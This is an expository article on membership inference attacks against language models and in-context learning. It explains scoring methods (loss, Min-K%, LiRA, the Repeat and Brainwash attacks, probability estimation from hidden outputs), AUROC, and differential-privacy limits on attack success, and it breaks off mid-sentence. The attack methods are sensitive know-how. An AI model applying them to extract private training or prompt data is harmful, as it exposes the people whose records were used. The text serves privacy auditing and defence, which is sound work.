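# Membership inference attacks on large language models: AUROC under different privacy budgets and member ratios

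## Membership inference, AUROC and the privacy budget

A membership inference attack is a procedure for telling whether a particular record was in the data behind a machine learning model. For a large language model, the record may be a document from the training data or an example that an operator has placed in the prompt. The attack gives each record a score, and a high score counts as a sign that the record was in the data. Researchers often report how well the scores work as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means that every member scores above every non-member. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that trains a model or answers a query, and it limits what any attack can learn about one record. The size of this limit is called the privacy budget, ε.

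Membership inference is older than language models. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace it to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an observer could infer whether a given genome had contributed to a database of published statistics. Shokri and colleagues later applied the attack to neural networks.

Membership can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data has learned the diagnosis. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) give this example in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, but doubt that such disclosures happen often. They argue that most training sets are only samples of a population, so a person can plausibly deny being in one, and that an attacker must be nearly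 certain of the result to learn anything new about them. Their review covers classifiers rather than text generators. Even on their view, the attack is still useful as a measuring tool. People can also use it to find out whether a company used their data, and attacks that extract whole passages from a model build on it.

### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote the attack down as an experiment with a coin flip, and later work has kept its shape:

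1. A challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set, and on tails it draws a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record and some form of access to the model, computes a score, and guesses "member" if the score exceeds a threshold.
4. The attacker wins if the guess matches the coin.

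Over many rounds, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of winning, minus one, which equals TPR minus FPR. An attacker who wins three rounds in four has an advantage of 0.5.

Step 2 draws members and non-members from the same population. If the non-members came from later years or another website, for example, an attacker could tell the two groups apart without consulting the model, and the result would not measure leakage.

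The membership inference game also applies to prompts. In in-context learning, an operator steers a model by putting worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies a service that searches a private collection for the examples most similar to each query and adds them to the prompt. The attacker has to determine whether the collection includes the query's own record, with everything else held the same.

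This version holds one record fixed and varies its membership, whereas most experiments take one model and compare many different records. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) reports a "record AUC" of this kind for a model that classifies rows of a table after reading other rows as context. The experiment used 1,014 rows of maternal health data and 4,000 random contexts of 507 rows each, arranged so that every row appeared in exactly 2,000 of them. Each row therefore has its own AUC, and the guarantee of differential privacy likewise concerns a fixed record. An AUC that pools many records reflects both the effect of membership and differences in how easy the records are to predict.

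### How an attack scores a record

The simplest score is the model's loss. Training adjusts a model to lower the loss on its training examples, so a low loss hints at membership. For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it:

L(x) = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The attack uses −L(x) as its score. Some papers use perplexity, which is e raised to the power L(x) and ranks texts in the same order. A good model predicts a nursery rhyme or a standard licence notice well whether or not that particular copy was in its training data, so Wu and Cao warn of many false positives. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least probable k per cent of the tokens, on the theory that an unseen text is more likely to contain a few words to which the model gives low probability.

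A reference model corrects for easy text more directly. The attacker asks a second model, which has not seen the record, how likely the text is, and scores the record by the difference:

score(x) = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x)

The nursery rhyme now scores near zero because both models predict it well. The gain depends on the reference model, whose training data should resemble the target's without overlapping it. Wu and Cao note that attackers can rarely meet both conditions.

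Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, take the correction further with their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the record's losses in each group. The attacker then computes how much likelier the target model's loss on the record is under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio of the two likelihoods gives the best possible test at any fixed false positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, since it uses the loss and not the whole model. It also takes a lot of compute when each shadow model needs its own training run. Attacks on prompts need far less, because the attacker can change the context thousands of times without training anything.

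*Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (2025) places one record in the prompt as the demonstration, asks the model about that same record, and uses the probability of the correct label as the membership score. For non-members, it keeps the same demonstration but asks about a different record.

All of these scores need probabilities, but an attacker without them can compare texts. In the Repeat attack from *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024), the attacker sends the model the first three words of the target text and lets it continue. A separate encoder turns the continuation and the true text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the score is their cosine similarity. Wen and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9 tended to work well. If the service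 returns only fixed labels such as "positive" and "negative", their Brainwash attack repeats the target record with a wrong label until the model outputs that label, and the score is the number of repetitions.

### From scores to AUROC

For example, an attack might give four members scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four non-members scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The curve starts at a threshold so high that the attack flags no records. As the threshold drops past one record at a time, each member it passes raises the TPR by 0.25, and each non-member raises the FPR by 0.25.

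| Threshold just below | Record passed | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (above all scores) | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | member | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | member | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | non-member | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | member | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | non-member | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | non-member | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | member | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | non-member | 1 | 1 |

Plotting TPR against FPR gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, with a step up for each member and a step right for each non-member. The area under it consists of four columns, one for each non-member, each 0.25 wide. Their heights are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × 3.00 = 0.75.

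Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a member with a non-member. The members at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all four non-members, the member at 0.6 outscores three, and the member at 0.3 outscores one, so 12 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly, or 0.75. The two methods agree because each column's height is the share of members that score above that column's non-member, so averaging the heights averages over all pairs. AUROC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, with ties counting as half.

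An attack that answers only "yes" or "no" produces many tied scores, so its ROC curve has a single point between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area under the curve of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. For such an attack, AUROC is therefore a linear rescaling of the advantage in the membership game, TPR − FPR.

Some papers multiply AUROC by 100. *Private PoEtry* (2026) reports an AUROC of 60.0 for an attack on unprotected prompt examples from AGNews, a collection of news items sorted by topic, and 52.9 when differential privacy protects them. This means the attack ranked the member above the non-member in 60% of pairs without protection and about 53% with it.

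The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Adding more non-members of the same kind therefore doesn't change the expected ROC curve, but it does make a flagged record less likely to be a member. AUROC also gives weight to thresholds at which the attack wrongly flags half of all non-members, so Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the TPR at a very low FPR.

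### What differential privacy promises

An AUROC describes one attack on one set of records, and a better attack may do better. Differential privacy sets a limit on all attacks at once. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that puts a number on the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The formal definition concerns a randomised procedure M, such as a training run, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

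Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing a single record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small additive allowance δ. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, about 7.4 at ε = 2, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), practitioners usually keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

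To apply the definition to the membership game, let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say "member". If D includes the record and D′ lacks it, the probability on the left is the attacker's TPR for that record and the probability on the right is the FPR. The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which limits the AUROC that any attack can reach.

Ponomareva and colleagues call an ε below ten reasonable and an ε below one strong. These thresholds are conventions. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows one record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 3,000, which is hard to call protection on its own. Part of the case for larger budgets is that the definition is pessimistic, since it assumes an attacker who knows every other record and has ample computing power. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend empirical tests alongside the guarantee, especially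 when ε is large.

By the post-processing property, further computation on a private output cannot weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the private data again. By composition, the privacy losses of separate releases from the same data add up, so two releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. Finer accounting gives lower totals over long sequences of releases.

### What counts as one record

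The definition protects "one record", and the system's designer decides what counts as a record. Ponomareva and colleagues call this the privacy unit. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the unit could be an article or a paragraph. A paragraph is easier to protect, but the guarantee is weaker, because someone who learns nothing from any one paragraph may still recognise the article. Units can also be larger than a document. If a bank customer mentions the same account number in twenty chats with the bank's assistant, a guarantee for each chat does little to hide the number. A user-level guarantee covers everything one customer has written, but it may not hide information that several customers share, such as a relative's illness that family members each discuss.

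The privacy guarantee for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, covers sequences of tokens rather than documents. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The data mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. Because ε grows in proportion to the number of units a text occupies, a passage that appears in seven sequences has an ε of up to 14, which raises the factor e^ε from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. An attack on whole documents therefore uses a different unit from this guarantee, even if both units are called "records".

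Papers also differ in which change to a dataset their privacy guarantee covers. Some add or remove a record, some blank one out, and some replace one with another. Ponomareva and colleagues consider the guarantee for replacement roughly twice as strong as the other two at the same ε, so budgets from different papers are not always comparable.

### Where the noise enters

Differential privacy is usually applied during training. In ordinary gradient descent, the software computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction to the batch average. DP-SGD, the differentially private version, first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, which limits how far any one example can move the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to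 the sum of the clipped gradients, before dividing by the batch size and updating the weights. Each step uses part of the privacy budget, and an accounting program calculates the total from σ, the number of steps and the batch sampling method. Random sampling lowers the total because an attacker cannot know which steps used a given record. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 steps with σ at about 0.61 and about 518,000 sequences per batch, and averaging over so many sequences reduced the effect of the noise. Private training lowered the model's quality to about that of non-private models from five years earlier. Because the privacy guarantee covers the weights, it also covers anything computed from them, a property called post-processing, so users can query the model without limit and use no more of the budget. Applying DP-SGD only during later fine-tuning protects the fine-tuning data but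 not the original training data.

Using private examples in a prompt involves no training run, so the noise has to be added to the answers. In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) split the private examples into disjoint groups, ask the model the user's question once with each group, and combine the replies with noise. When the replies are labels, they are counted as votes. If ten groups vote seven to three for "positive", changing one private example affects only one group, so the count can move to six against four at worst. The system adds Gaussian noise to both counts and releases only the winning label, and with enough noise a shift of one vote rarely affects the result. Free text needs another method because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens, so two groups will hardly ever give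 the same one. Wu and colleagues either average the replies' embeddings with noise and match the result to a sentence written without private examples, or select frequent keywords with a differentially private algorithm. In *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning*, Joo, Koh and Jung (2025) cluster the embeddings with a differentially private algorithm and then pick the nearest replies that the model produced from public examples. In all these schemes, every answer uses some of the privacy budget, so the operator has to plan for a total number of queries.

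### Levels of access

An attacker with the weights can compute any of the scores above and inspect the model's internal activations. With less access, an attacker may be able to submit text and see token probabilities. This is enough for loss and reference scores if the interface reports probabilities for the tokens of the attacker's own text, not only for those the model generates. With the least access, the attacker sees only generated text. Authors label these levels of access inconsistently. "Black-box" usually means access to outputs without weights, but "grey-box" can mean that the attacker also holds a sample of the training data, as in Wu and Cao's survey, or that the attacker sees probabilities, as in *TabPATE* (2026).

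*TabPATE* suggests how much the attacker's level of access can matter for models that read table rows as context. An attack using only predicted labels averaged an AUC of 0.55, and one using probabilities averaged 0.73. When the attacker could also insert examples into the context, the figures rose to 0.81 and 0.96. The attacks also differ in method, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of access.

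Hiding probabilities is a weaker defence than it appears from these numbers. Wen and colleagues argue that it can lead to premature claims of privacy, because it blocks the standard attacks but not text-based ones such as Repeat and Brainwash. An attacker can also estimate the missing probabilities. Kulkarni and colleagues run a local reference model on growing prefixes of a text and record, for each prefix, how similar the predicted word is to the true one and what probability the model assigned to the true word. They then fit a regression that predicts this probability from the similarity. The attacker sends the same prefixes to the remote service, measures how similar its visible predictions are to the true words, and uses the regression to estimate the log-probabilities. This assumes that the relation between similarity and probability carries over from one model to the other, which Kulkarni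 and colleagues concede may not be true. The estimate separated members from non-members best when the two models were of similar size.

The guarantee from DP-SGD holds at all these levels because it covers the weights and everything computed from them. Noisy aggregation guarantees privacy only for the released answers, so it doesn't protect against anyone who can read the prompts or the individual replies combined into an answer.

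## The highest AUROC that a privacy budget allows

Differential privacy limits every attack on every record to TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack that flags 10% of non-members can flag at most 27% of members. The inequality holds at every threshold, so it limits the whole ROC curve and therefore the area under it.

### The region open to an ROC curve

A mirror inequality limits the attacker's "non-member" answers. Let S be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to say "non-member", and exchange the two datasets in the definition. The attacker gives this answer with probability 1 − FPR when the record is absent and 1 − TPR when it is present, so

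1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a procedure is differentially private exactly when every test on every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies both inequalities. ε and δ alone therefore determine the best possible ROC curve, which can be found by drawing two straight lines.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, write this boundary as the smallest share of members that an attack must miss when its FPR is α:

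f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − α)}

On the ROC plot, the highest possible TPR at an FPR of α is 1 − f(α). This bound starts at a TPR of δ when the FPR is 0 and rises with slope e^ε. It bends at FPR = (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), where the share of members missed equals the FPR, then continues with the gentler slope e^(−ε) until it reaches a TPR of 1 at FPR = 1 − δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0, the bend is at an FPR of 0.269 and a TPR of 0.731.

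Two triangles fill the space between this boundary and the top left corner of the plot. One has its base on the left edge and the other on the top edge. Each base has length 1 − δ, and each triangle's height is the distance from that edge to the bend, (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). Together they cover (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε) of the unit square, which leaves

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε)

With δ = 0 the limit simplifies to e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

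| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest advantage (TPR − FPR) | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.462 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.905 | 0.953 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9993 | 0.9997 |

The table uses δ = 0. A δ of 10⁻⁵ would raise each AUROC limit by less than 0.00001.

This upper limit is the tightest that ε alone can guarantee, because a simple procedure reaches it. The procedure publishes whether a record is in the data, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. This satisfies ε-differential privacy. An attacker who repeats the published answer has a TPR of e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and an FPR of 1/(1 + e^ε), which are the coordinates of the bend in the boundary.

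Conversely, *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that an attack's measured success gives a lower bound on the true ε. With δ = 0, an AUROC of A requires ε ≥ ln(A/(1 − A)), so a reliable measurement of 0.60 would refute any claim of ε below about 0.4.

### Limits on the attacker's advantage

Earlier proofs limited the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, rather than the area. Yeom and colleagues gave the first such limit, e^ε − 1. No advantage can exceed 1, so their formula says nothing once ε passes ln 2, or about 0.69. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, improved it to 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), which never goes above 1. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, then added the two inequalities together and rearranged the sum to get

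TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the three formulas give 1.72, 0.63 and 0.46. The last is the tightest possible bound at δ = 0, because randomized response, which sometimes publishes a false answer, reaches it exactly. On the ROC plot, this bound is the height of the bend above the diagonal. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the limit at any FPR α as 1 − f(α) − α, which shrinks towards zero at both ends of the plot.

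The maximum advantage alone gives a looser limit on AUROC than ε does. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022), a paper on generative adversarial networks, shows that a maximum advantage of V implies an AUROC of at most ½ + V − V²/2. For V = 0.46, this bound is 0.86, well above the 0.73 that ε = 1 allows. The bound is looser because an advantage of 0.46 could in principle come from an attack that flags 46% of members and no non-members. Such an attack is impossible under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), where a TPR above zero requires an FPR above zero.

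### The limit for Gaussian noise

The noise in DP-SGD is Gaussian, and an attacker facing Gaussian noise can do much less than the table suggests. Suppose that a system publishes one number, that a single record can shift this number by at most Δ, and that the noise has standard deviation s. What matters to the attacker is the ratio μ = Δ/s. Dong and colleagues define μ-Gaussian differential privacy by comparison with this case. Detecting the record must be at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether it came from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at μ, when both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest ROC curve is then

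TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Counting pairs gives the area. A member's score comes from the curve centred at μ and a non-member's from the curve centred at 0. Their difference has mean μ and variance 2, so the member scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(μ/√2)

Kaissis, Knolle and colleagues (2021), in *A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy*, derive the same expression for the worst case.

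To compare this with the earlier limit, ε and δ have to be converted to μ. Dong and colleagues state the exact relation:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For a fixed ε, a larger μ always gives a larger δ, so a program can find the matching μ by trial and bisection. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, tabulate the results for common budgets. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion gives these limits:

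| ε | μ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest AUROC, Gaussian noise | Highest AUROC from ε alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.1% | 0.509 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.0% | 0.575 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 5.4% | 0.694 | 0.953 |
| 8 | 1.67 | 25% | 0.881 | 0.9997 |

Gaussian noise at ε = 8 thus has about the same AUROC limit as an unspecified procedure at ε = 2.

The same formula applies to private examples in a prompt when the system answers by a noisy vote. Moving one vote changes two counts by one each, a distance of √2, so adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each count gives μ = √2/σ. Over k answers, μ grows by a factor of √k. With σ = 10, the AUROC limit is 0.54 after one answer and 0.84 after 100.

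A lower AUROC limit does not guarantee better protection at very low false positive rates, which matter when an attacker wants to be nearly certain about a few people. Gaussian noise with μ = 0.5 has an AUROC limit of 0.64, compared with 0.73 for pure differential privacy at ε = 1. But this level of pure differential privacy limits the TPR to 2.7 times the FPR, while under μ = 0.5 the ratio can reach 4.8 at an FPR of 0.1% and 8.3 at an FPR of 0.001% (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*).

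### Why one pair of ε and δ understates the protection

A procedure with Gaussian noise satisfies infinitely many pairs of ε and δ, but papers usually report only one. For example, the noise in the last row of the table (μ = 1.67) would be reported as (8, 10⁻⁵), but it also satisfies (1, 0.39). Papers wouldn't report a δ as large as 0.39, but this pair limits the AUROC to 0.90, while the reported pair allows 0.9997. Each pair gives a piecewise-linear upper bound on the ROC curve, and the curve has to stay below all of these bounds. Together they form the smooth Gaussian curve, which limits the AUROC to 0.881.

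Gomez and colleagues analyze an image classifier that another group trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The reported ε and δ alone would allow an attack with a 10% FPR to find more than 99.9% of members. The full privacy accounting gives μ = 1.57, which limits such an attack to 61% of members. By the formula above, the AUROC limit for attacks on that classifier is 0.87.

Reporting a single (ε, δ) pair also makes budgets hard to compare. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is slightly more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31).

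The conversion is valid only if we know how the noise was added. A procedure could publish a record in full with probability δ and still satisfy its (ε, δ) guarantee, but no finite μ would describe it. For DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues compute the whole curve numerically and take the smallest μ that safely covers it. As a rule of thumb, they find that this μ overstates the maximum advantage by at most two percentage points when the noise multiplier σ is at least 2 and training runs for at least 400 steps. VaultGemma, Google's privately trained language model, used a σ of about 0.61, which is too low for this rule. Its published ε of 2 alone gives an AUROC limit of 0.88 for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and finding a lower limit would require the full accounting.

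### Conditions for the limit

The derivation compares training with and without a record, with nothing else changed, so the records included in an experiment must be chosen at random. Humphries and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this, and their advantage limit holds in both. In the first, the attacker knows all the other records and two candidates for the last place, and a coin flip decides which candidate the model trains on. In the second, the membership game of Yeom and colleagues, the coin flip decides only which record the attacker receives. The AUROC limit also holds when many records are pooled, because each record's pair of rates lies inside the same convex region, and so does the average of the pairs.

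Members and non-members also have to come from the same population, as in that game. If all the members come from one hospital and the non-members from others, the model may reveal which hospital supplied its data. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits the effect of one patient, not the combined effect of thousands of similar patients. For n related records, the guarantee weakens from ε to nε. When Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split a dataset into members and non-members, attacks could reach perfect accuracy despite differentially private training.

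The attack must not use the membership labels it is supposed to guess. Erlingsson and colleagues point out that choosing the threshold with the largest measured advantage gives the attacker extra information and makes the bound less rigorous. AUROC needs no single threshold, but the same problem arises if researchers try several scores, or several values of k in the Min-K% attack, on the same test records and report the best result.

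A measured AUROC can also exceed the limit by chance, because the limit applies to averages over many coin flips and training runs. With 100 members and 100 non-members, the AUROC of random guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.04. About one in thirty such tests would score above 0.575, the Gaussian limit for ε = 1, even with no leakage.

### Swapping one record for another

So far the two datasets have differed by one added record. Some attackers already know that a person is in the data and want to learn something else, such as which of two diagnoses the record contains. The two datasets then have the same size, but one record is swapped for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes a swap as one removal plus one addition. Applying the definition of differential privacy twice turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for adding and removing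 records into a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for swaps.

When a record is replaced rather than removed, the AUROC limit from ε alone rises from 0.73 to 0.88 at ε = 1. For Gaussian noise, μ doubles, and the limit rises from 0.575 to 0.648 at ε = 1, from 0.694 to 0.845 at ε = 3, and from 0.881 to 0.991 at ε = 8. The doubling occurs because DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a length of at most C. Removing a record therefore shifts the sum of the gradients by at most C, while replacing it with a record whose gradient points the opposite way can shift the sum by up to 2C.

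*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin et al., 2025) tested this on models trained with DP-SGD. In its most extreme test, the two candidate records had opposite gradients of the maximum length, and all other records contributed nothing. Across 25,000 simulated runs, the leakage exceeded the ε computed for adding or removing a record and closely matched the ε computed for swapping one. Another test fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 pictures, 2,500 times, with one record in half the runs and its replacement in the other half. The leakage again exceeded the add/remove ε when each batch included a large share of the data. Doubling the add/remove ε is a safe general rule for swaps, but the paper found that computing the swap ε directly for DP-SGD gives a noticeably smaller value.

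The distinction between replacing a record and adding or removing one also affects ordinary membership tests. In the game of Yeom and colleagues, the training set has a fixed size, so if the record is absent, another has taken its place. The same is true of a prompt with a fixed number of examples. If the published ε refers to adding and removing records, the general argument requires 2ε for these tests. The published ε applies unchanged to a test that includes each record by a separate coin flip, so that the size of the dataset varies.

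### Why real attacks fall short at large ε

Practical attacks on models with ε of 8 or more often do little better than guessing, although ε = 8 alone allows an AUROC of up to 0.9997. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, attribute much of this gap to the attacker's limited knowledge. The privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other record, but a real attacker usually knows only what kind of people the data came from.

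They model such an attacker as someone who has a list of 2n records and knows that a random half of them went into the data. Their measure of what this attacker can learn, practical membership privacy, has a parameter ε̃ that works like ε and limits the probability of a correct guess to 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)). For any procedure with ε-differential privacy, ε̃ is at most ε and can be far smaller.

In one simulation, a private algorithm picked one of 32 candidate values as the centre of six data points. The points came from a 5-dimensional normal distribution, and two of the twelve points on the attacker's list were extreme outliers. With ε = 10, the algorithm had an ε̃ of about 0.12, so the attacker could guess correctly at most 53% of the time. The attacker could not tell one outlier's effect from the other's without knowing the other five points, which would let them subtract those points' influence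 and see whether an outlier was present.

In other simulations by Lowy and colleagues, the attacker's ignorance played a smaller role. They also calculated ε for the particular list of records, still assuming an attacker who knows all the others. For one-dimensional data without planted outliers, the general guarantee was ε ≈ 28.5, the figure for that list was 5, and ε̃ was 2.14. The drop from 28.5 to 5 arises because the guarantee covers every possible dataset and this one was easy to protect, not because of the attacker's ignorance. The simulations used 6 or 100 records and simple statistics such as a mean, so they are weak evidence of how large either effect is in a language model trained with DP-SGD.

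Part of the puzzle also comes from how they state it. They call ε ≥ 7 essentially vacuous because pure differential privacy then allows an attacker to be right more than 99.9% of the time. But Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits the attacker to about 80%, even if the attacker knows every other record. Older accounting methods widened the gap further by giving a larger ε for the same noise. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a classifier with a fixed amount of noise and calculated ε as 125 by simple addition over the training steps, but as 1 by a more refined method. An attack on that classifier would have looked surprisingly weak for ε = 125 but unremarkable for ε = 1.

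Leakage also depends on the record itself. Pradhan and colleagues kept the other records the same for every model in a comparison, so uncertainty about those records cannot explain any difference. When they trained a small network from scratch on shopping records and inserted gradients of the maximum length, the leakage came close to the theoretical limit. Inserting actual records instead produced much less leakage, below even the add/remove figure. Part of this difference may be due to access, because they measured the first result from the model's weights and the second from its outputs. But an ordinary record's gradient also changes direction during training and may be shorter than the clipping length C, while the noise is always scaled to C. *On the privacy-utility trade-off in differentially private hierarchical text classification* (2021) similarly argues that an attack on a text classifier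 can reach the advantage limit only if the data's real influence on training matches the clipping length.

The guarantee and practice also differ in how much access the attacker has. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) notes that the DP-SGD guarantee covers attackers who can watch and alter the gradients during training, whereas a user of a text interface sees only what the finished model writes.

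A provider has more control over some of these reasons than others. The type of noise is fixed when training ends, but Lowy and colleagues warn that later releases of information can reduce an attacker's ignorance. They also warn that their measure, unlike ε, cannot be summed over successive releases. They use the measure to interpret differential privacy and advise against adopting it as a substitute.

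## What the ratio of members to non-members changes

None of the AUROC limits above depends on how many members and non-members a test uses. The expected AUROC is the same whether a test uses equal numbers or four non-members for every member, as one experiment on private prompts does. But the ratio affects how often a flagged record is really a member and how far a measured AUROC can stray from its expected value by chance. It can also change the attack itself if the attack learns from the test records.

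### Why AUROC stays the same

The TPR depends only on the members and the FPR only on the non-members. In the earlier example with four of each, the attack ranked 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. If the test had 16 non-members instead, four at each of the original scores, the attack would rank 48 of the 64 pairs correctly, and the AUROC would still be 0.75.

Real non-members would not repeat the same scores exactly. But if they come from the same population as the first four, each new pair is as likely to be ranked correctly as each old one. AUROC is the average over all pairs, so its expected value is the same at any ratio, provided the attack scores every record by the same fixed rule.

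### Precision and prior odds

Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members. In a test with M members and N non-members, an attack flags on average TPR · M members and FPR · N non-members, so

precision = TPR · M / (TPR · M + FPR · N)

An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 5% flags 10 members and 5 non-members among 100 of each, for a precision of 67%. If there are 400 non-members instead, it flags 20 of them and the precision is 33%. With 9,900 non-members, it flags 495 and the precision is 2%, although the AUROC is the same in all three cases.

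The formula is simpler in odds. Before the attack, the odds that a random record is a member are M to N. Among flagged records, the odds are

posterior odds = prior odds × TPR/FPR

The attack in the example doubles the odds at every ratio, from 1:1 to 2:1, from 1:4 to 2:4, and from 1:99 to 2:99.

Pure differential privacy (δ = 0) requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, so the multiplier can never exceed e^ε:

posterior odds ≤ e^ε × prior odds

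The ratio of members to non-members changes the limit on an attack's precision but not the limit on its AUROC. At ε = 1, prior odds of membership of 1:1 can rise to at most 2.72:1, a precision of 73%, while prior odds of 1:4 can rise to at most 0.68:1, a precision of 40%. The AUROC limit is 0.73 at both ratios. It matches the precision limit at 1:1 because both equal e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues proved this limit on precision for training sets sampled at random from a larger pool in *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022). They also suggest that a company with more data than it needs could defend against attacks by training on a random subset, which lowers the prior odds for an attacker who knows the pool but not the selection. If each record has a 1% chance of selection and ε = 2, no attack can exceed 6.9% precision.

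This limit fails when δ is above zero and the attack flags very few records. Thudi and colleagues give the example of a single-weight model trained for one step, with Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One record has an even chance of being in the data, and if present it lowers the weight by 1 before noise is added. The attacker guesses "member" only when the final weight is below some threshold. As the threshold drops, precision rises towards 100%, whereas pure differential privacy would limit it to 73%. However, with their noise level of 4.04, precision exceeds 73% only when the attack detects the record in fewer than about one in 9,000 of the runs that include it.

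If the FPR is fixed, a limit on precision exists for δ above zero as well. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, by Jayaraman and colleagues, derives it from the boundary f(α), the smallest share of members that an attack must miss at an FPR of α. With γ non-members for every member,

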